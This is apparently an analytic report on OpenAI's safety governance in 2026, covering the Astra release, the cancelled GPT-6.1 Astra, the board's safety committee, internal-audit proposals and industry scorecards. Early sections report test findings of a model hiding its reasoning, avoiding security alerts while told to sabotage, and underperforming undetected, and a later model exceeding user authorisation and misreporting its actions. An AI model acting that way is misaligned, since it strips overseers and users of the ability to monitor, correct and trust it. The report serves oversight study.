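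Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. In one set of tests, researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or to think about something else. When the chain of thought was roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra could, for example, fill its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answer a history question correctly.

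When researchers told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's systems in a simulation and hide it, the model sometimes avoided triggering an alert urgent enough to page the security team. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. These findings weaken the case for release, because monitoring was one of the two main protections against unauthorised actions.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explained that the worrying results came mostly from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra had otherwise respected restrictions better than its predecessor. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on tests of the model's good behaviour, which are also less reliable if the model can hide its reasoning. OpenAI said it would not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models were aligned, and promised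 to explain its approach later.

Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card. It added that seeing no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and explained how the tests were related to Astra's training. These additions qualify the result of zero attempts at cheating. Even if the tests had been perfectly realistic, zero failures in 100 of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The people who approved the release may have known all this, but the public got the explanation only after the launch.

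In an essay published three days after the launch, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing", according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wanted safety frameworks such as OpenAI's to become mandatory, with auditors, governments and international bodies enforcing them.

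The three posts from August 7, September 1 and September 3 attribute each judgment only to "we" and don't name the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the SSC or an executive as having approved anything. Under the framework, the SAG should have reviewed the evidence, and Altman or a delegate should have accepted the residual risk. If Kolter's account describes the usual practice, the SSC would then have held a final review. All of this may have happened.

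### Setting the standard during the decision

The framework still specified no safeguards for a Critical model, so whoever approved Astra had to judge whether its safeguards were sufficient without an earlier list to check them against. OpenAI had developed or strengthened many of these safeguards in the weeks before launch.

When OpenAI announced the delay, it defended this approach by describing the framework as a guide for noticing new capabilities and then planning a response. It said it had done the same in June 2025, when its models approached the High level in biology. The two cases are only partly comparable, because the framework already had requirements for High models by then.

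A better defence is that a list written in 2025 would probably have missed what OpenAI learned from the July intrusion.

This defence is much weaker for the procedure than for the technical safeguards. Without knowing how a Critical model would work, OpenAI could have decided in 2025 who must approve it, which outsiders must test it and whether the SSC must consent. Not For Private Gain gave the company credit for promising in August to update the framework, but objected that it was doing so in response to an incident.

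### The cancelled model

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Gangwar reported that it was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

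Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons to the Wall Street Journal. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a calendar, and the agent also reads the user's email and deletes some messages. If the agent reports this, the user can restore the messages and restrict its access, but if it reports only the calendar changes, the user has no reason to check the email.

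Neither test measures a dangerous capability, so the cancellation did not depend on the model crossing a new threshold. Two existing OpenAI rules could justify it, although the company is not known to have cited either. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI made deception and unreliability formal reasons to block a launch. It had also said that models with Astra's hacking ability must meet a very high standard of alignment, among other requirements.

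### Staff, executives or the committee?

It isn't publicly known who made the final decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's explanation suggests that her staff assessed the model and were unhappy with it, but not that she made the final decision. Under the published framework, the chief executive or a delegate does that. Most likely, therefore, executives accepted advice from the safety staff. There is no public evidence that the SSC asked for the cancellation.

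Who made the choice would affect what outsiders can expect next time. If it was Altman, he could choose differently when the model is more valuable. If Jain's staff could stop the launch on their own, they had far more power than the people who tested GPT-4o in 2024, when OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance. If it was the SSC, this would be the first time the public could connect its power to a particular model.

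When OpenAI cancelled the release, it lost a product it had expected to sell within weeks. But GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI had just launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so customers only missed an upgrade. A launch would also have been awkward because Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development (photo caption in The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Nobody yet knows whether OpenAI would cancel a model it needed to keep up with a competitor.

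*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) supports the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The case for this is strong, because a regulator would not lose sales by saying no. But the experience with GPT-5.6 shows that moving the decision to the government is not enough. Officials had a say over who could use that model, and the public learned even less about their reasons than it later learned from Jain. An outside decision-maker would need published criteria and a duty to explain its decisions.

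Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. There seems to be no public account of who approved it. If it scored better than the cancelled model on staying within its authority and reporting what it had done, that would explain why OpenAI released it, but it would not show whether the SSC had seen the scores before the release.

### A small committee with a growing workload

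The SSC's part-time members have no known staff of their own, and Kolter confirmed at the trial that OpenAI's nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, according to Not For Private Gain. The hires OpenAI's nonprofit has announced work mainly on grants and general operations, and in September it still had no chief executive.

Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and the company, suggests that this is deliberate. Asked about staff for AI safety research, he said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit can oversee the company without its own research laboratory, but it needs someone to read the test reports and notice what is missing, and directors with other jobs may not have time.

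September is an example of how much there was to read. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its system card on September 22 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. On September 29 it added "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, but an agent that works all the time can cause different problems from a chatbot that waits for a question. The committee would need to know about a product like this before it could decide whether to review it.

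The committee also depends heavily on its chair, Kolter. California's agreement with OpenAI names only two people, Kolter and the state's attorney general (Fortune, 2025). A successor might be less willing to ask for a delay.

Commercial ties are a bigger problem on the full board than on the committee. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the nonprofit's ten directors have business links to OpenAI or its market. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July and whose companies, Nubank and BNY, are OpenAI customers. Only one of the six, Adam D'Angelo, was among the four directors who formed the independent committee in 2024. He is counted because his company, Quora, runs a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer.

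Later in September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano helped pioneer training AI models from human feedback, and he is the committee's second member, after Kolter, with deep technical knowledge of AI. His appointment partly addresses Rosie Campbell's concern that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis had too little experience in AI safety. If Christiano serves only on the nonprofit's board, he also fills the second nonprofit-only seat that the attorneys general required by late October. He can help the committee ask better questions about test reports, but it would still need staff to check the answers.

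OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the Hugging Face intrusion. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of the company's safety reports, had also resigned and publicly called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

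The delay of Astra and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra support OpenAI's reply, but they don't refute Robinson, because a company can stop a bad model and still make it hard for staff to raise problems. His criticism deserves attention because outsiders judge OpenAI's releases largely from the safety reports, and he knew from his job how the company produced them. The SSC could ask him what he thought was missing from those reports and compare his answer with what its members had received before each launch.

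## What researchers recommended and how companies scored, 2022 to 2026

A bank's directors can ask its internal auditors, who report to the board, what the bank's risk reports left out, rather than having to ask a former employee. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has recommended since 2022 that AI developers adopt a similar arrangement. Other researchers have drawn ideas from a wider range of older industries or proposed changes to company law, and some now score developers on the measures they have adopted.

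### Who would sit in each line

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett set out who at an AI company would fill each line. Managers who build products or lead research projects form the first line and handle the risks of their own work. They answer to one executive, such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advised against splitting that executive's role between people because doing so can dilute responsibility.

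The second line consists of risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, led by a chief risk officer. Schuett thought companies should generally not give this role to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see risk management as their job. OpenAI has done roughly the opposite, since its safety researchers test the models and its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the results.

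Internal auditors form the third line. They might test whether researchers can get around a policy that requires them to assess a model's impact, or hire outsiders to look for risks that everyone else missed. In 2022 the big technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Smaller laboratories such as OpenAI usually had none.

OpenAI's current bodies fit the model only roughly:

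| Role | Closest equivalent at OpenAI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First line: builds models and manages their risks | Research and product teams | They have launch dates to meet |
| Second line: advises and challenges | Safety staff, the SAG, legal and compliance departments | Leadership appoints the SAG and can decide without it |
| Third line: checks the other two for the board | Outside auditors of security controls | OpenAI has not named an auditor for its safety work as a whole |
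| Board: oversees everyone | Safety and Security Committee | Part-time directors with no known staff of their own |

The third line is clearly the weakest. An auditor might not have noticed the message board that OpenAI's agents used in the summer of 2026, because the episode lasted about eight weeks and audits are usually further apart than that. But OpenAI's weak monitoring of research and testing was a lasting gap. Auditors are good at finding such gaps, and they could have reported this one to the Safety and Security Committee before anything went wrong.

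### The case for an internal auditor

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gave three reasons for creating this role.

Auditors could find safety practices that seem sound but do not work. They could ask why the company runs some tests and not others, and challenge researchers who interpret a worrying result too generously. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework. A pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

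A chief auditor would also tell the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of the risks. Schuett thought it hard to know what an auditor would have changed at OpenAI in 2023, but later reporting strengthens the case for having one. Helen Toner, then a director, had to ask for the release board's paperwork to learn what it had approved. An auditor would check such paperwork routinely.

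Finally, employees could take their concerns to the auditors. Auditors are independent of management but work inside the company, so an engineer could show them confidential material without leaking it.

Schuett also described the drawbacks. Auditors slow things down, and he thought they could have delayed GPT-4's release by weeks or months beyond the six months OpenAI spent on safety work. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors. Few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor who can't follow the technical argument will mostly check whether forms are complete. As of 2024, he had found no sign that any leading developer had an internal audit function, and he argued that regulators might eventually have to require one.

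A follow-up paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses what auditors should cover, how much technical information they need, whether to employ them or hire an outside firm, and how often they should work. Frequency is especially difficult to settle because companies can make several release decisions in a short time. OpenAI released three models and cancelled a fourth in September 2026. The board could learn from an annual audit whether the process was sound, but the audit would come too late for most individual launches.

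Lawmakers have started to adopt similar ideas. The EU Code asks companies to assign someone, such as a chief audit executive, to assure the board that their risk management is adequate. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### What 51 experts supported in 2023

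In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Fifty-one experts replied between April 26 and May 8, 2023, rating 50 statements from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

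A majority supported every practice but one, and seven practices had the support of 98% of those who rated them. These seven included assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit models, and monitoring how people use them. Support for changes to a company's structure was a little weaker:

| Practice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
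| Have third parties audit models | 1.8 |
| Set up a risk committee of the board | 1.4 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Set up an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Treat updates to a model like new models | 1.1 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
| Avoid deploying a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other developers before deploying a powerful model | 0.4 |

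Later events suggest that two of the lower ratings were too low. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o was an update to an existing model, and the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems ran on models that OpenAI was using internally. The experts favoured stricter treatment of both updates and internal use, but less strongly than they favoured tests before a launch.

The statements were abstract, which makes the high level of agreement less impressive. Someone can support "an internal audit team" without saying who appoints it or what happens when it objects. The researchers suspect that more specific wording would have lowered the ratings. They also didn't ask people the reasons for their ratings.

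About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and the researchers acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. The makeup of the sample may have affected the ratings for ordinary corporate structures. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the standard term for managing all of a company's risks together. The researchers suggest that future surveys include more people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

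Company staff gave higher ratings overall than academics or people from nonprofits and think tanks. They rated notifying a government before deployment at 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 among academics, but with so few respondents this difference was not statistically significant. The company ratings are not promises, since the survey was anonymous and supporting a practice did not commit a company to adopting it.

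### A framework from other industries and a change in the law

Simeon Campos and others proposed a fuller system in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), based on practices in industries where safety is paramount. It has four parts:

- **Risk identification:** work out what could go wrong.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** decide how much risk is tolerable and turn that into thresholds that staff can measure.
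- **Risk treatment:** put safeguards in place and keep checking them.
- **Risk governance:** decide who is responsible and who oversees them.

The parts depend on one another. If a company has never said how much risk it will tolerate, its board committee has nothing to compare test results with and will probably just ask whether the executives feel comfortable.

In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues made a similar comparison with established risk management and listed the problems that AI developers have yet to solve. They count a measure as mitigation only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Under that definition, a chief executive who accepts the residual risk of a launch has not mitigated it.

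Two law professors, Fan and Nguyen (2025), go further and propose that the law require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* studies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had each adopted an unusual legal form and justified it partly by safety concerns. They consider these forms full of conflicts of interest.

A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing the committee when it became inconvenient. A company can easily drop a voluntary arrangement. For example, xAI became a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to the Future of Life Institute.

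But the law would also have to specify who sits on the committee. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually insist on board seats when they invest in a startup, and often hold most of its votes. A committee of those investors would satisfy a law that only required a committee to exist, but its members would lose money from every delay they ordered.

### Banks had risk managers before 2008

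Banks had risk managers and auditors before the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and many of those banks failed or needed rescuing, so it is reasonable to ask why AI companies should copy them.

Schuett takes the objection seriously and cites two critics, Arndorfer and Minto, who found that banks had rewarded first-line staff for profit rather than caution. Second-line staff were often too close to the people they were supposed to challenge, or did not understand the business well enough to challenge them. The quality of internal audit depended on the individual auditors. Other critics warned that several layers of control create a false sense of security, because each layer relies on the others. AI developers have already had some of these problems. For example, the staff who had to finish testing GPT-4o by a fixed launch date faced much the same pressure as a risk manager at a bank.

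Schuett replies that the crisis is only weak evidence against the three lines model, since the banks may have applied it badly. Many risk professionals first heard of the model after the crisis, when regulators began to recommend it. He is also cautious about the evidence in its favour. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but companies may just be copying one another.

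He found no good study of whether the three lines as a whole reduce risk, but there is some evidence that internal audit alone does. A survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the actual risk may not have fallen more.

The banks' experience is a good reason to doubt that a new committee or job title will protect anyone by itself. It is a weaker reason to oppose giving the board its own auditor, because most AI developers have no such auditor for their safety work, so their boards depend even more on what executives tell them. The auditor's independence and technical skill would matter more than which oversight model the company says it follows.

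### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute did not tell the experts how to weight the indicators, and it averaged their grades.

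Anthropic came first overall with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The institute gives OpenAI's score as a C in its table but a C+ in its text, so small differences between grades deserve little weight.

Two of the six areas bear most directly on internal oversight:

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | What the index reports about decisions |
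|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− | Named officers and outside reviews, but a weaker promise to pause |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Leadership can override the SAG |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | No clear decision-maker and no audit |
| Meta | D+ | C− | No stated board power over deployment |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | No published framework |
| xAI | F | D | No defined decision-maker, adviser, auditor or overseer |
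| Z.ai | F | D− | No published framework |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | F | F | No published framework |

The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the SAG. It asked Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer, set up an independent audit and make clear who can stop a deployment without the executives' agreement.

Three of the governance grade's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's legal structure. Most of the evidence on who decides about a release counts towards the safety frameworks grade instead. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored almost the same on the quality of their whistleblowing policies, between 5.4 and 5.7 out of 10. Anthropic's much better governance grade must therefore reflect other things, such as its trust, its decision to publish its policy, or how it has treated staff who object. Anthropic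 changed its voting structure when it went public that autumn, so the experts might grade it differently today.

The institute also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not. The answers included information that was not public. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after it was already in broad internal use. It was the only company to explain how its outside tests related to internal use, and the institute criticised it for the delay. A company can lose marks for what it discloses, though refusing to answer also counts against it.

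The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its 37 indicators, in the area of information sharing, records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could have excellent internal controls and still disagree with that policy, but this indicator does not affect the two areas in the table. The institute also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

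### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers independently scored every company. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

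The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%.

The researchers used only what the companies had published, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Companies sometimes have good reason not to disclose. They scored especially badly on protecting model weights, and describing those defences in full might help a thief. The paper gives two different averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The 17% figure matches the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, two others must have met one, and eleven met none, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 16.7%.

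High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce them and got full marks because the commitment did not apply. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has met them, and require companies to publish it.

The indicator closest to internal oversight measured whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, passed. OpenAI had the highest total score but failed this indicator.

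### Why the scores disagree

Differences in method and timing help explain why OpenAI scored 83.3% with Wang and colleagues but got a C from the Future of Life Institute. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that contradicted it. OpenAI earned many points for work such as testing its models and reporting their capabilities. Eighteen months later, the institute's experts judged how good the company's practices were.

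The two scorings also differ on Google. It did better than OpenAI at empowering its safety teams in the White House study, but worse in both of the institute's oversight areas. Wang and colleagues gave Google credit because its trust and safety staff assess products before launch and can use a full range of tools to block malicious users. The institute marked it down because Google's framework does not identify who makes the final decision. The two assessments can both be right, because a safety team can take part in every launch without having the power to stop one.

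Scores like these help identify missing rules and track whether companies keep publishing what they promised. They are much less useful for predicting how a company will respond when its safety team objects to a lucrative product, because a company can improve its grade by rewriting a document, and managers may listen to objections even where the document is poor. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims independently and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

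Records of actual decisions would help more. Google's reviewers turned down credit-scoring products in 2019, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, almost four months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. If companies published how often their reviewers objected to a launch and how often executives overruled them, future graders could compare those numbers instead of policies.
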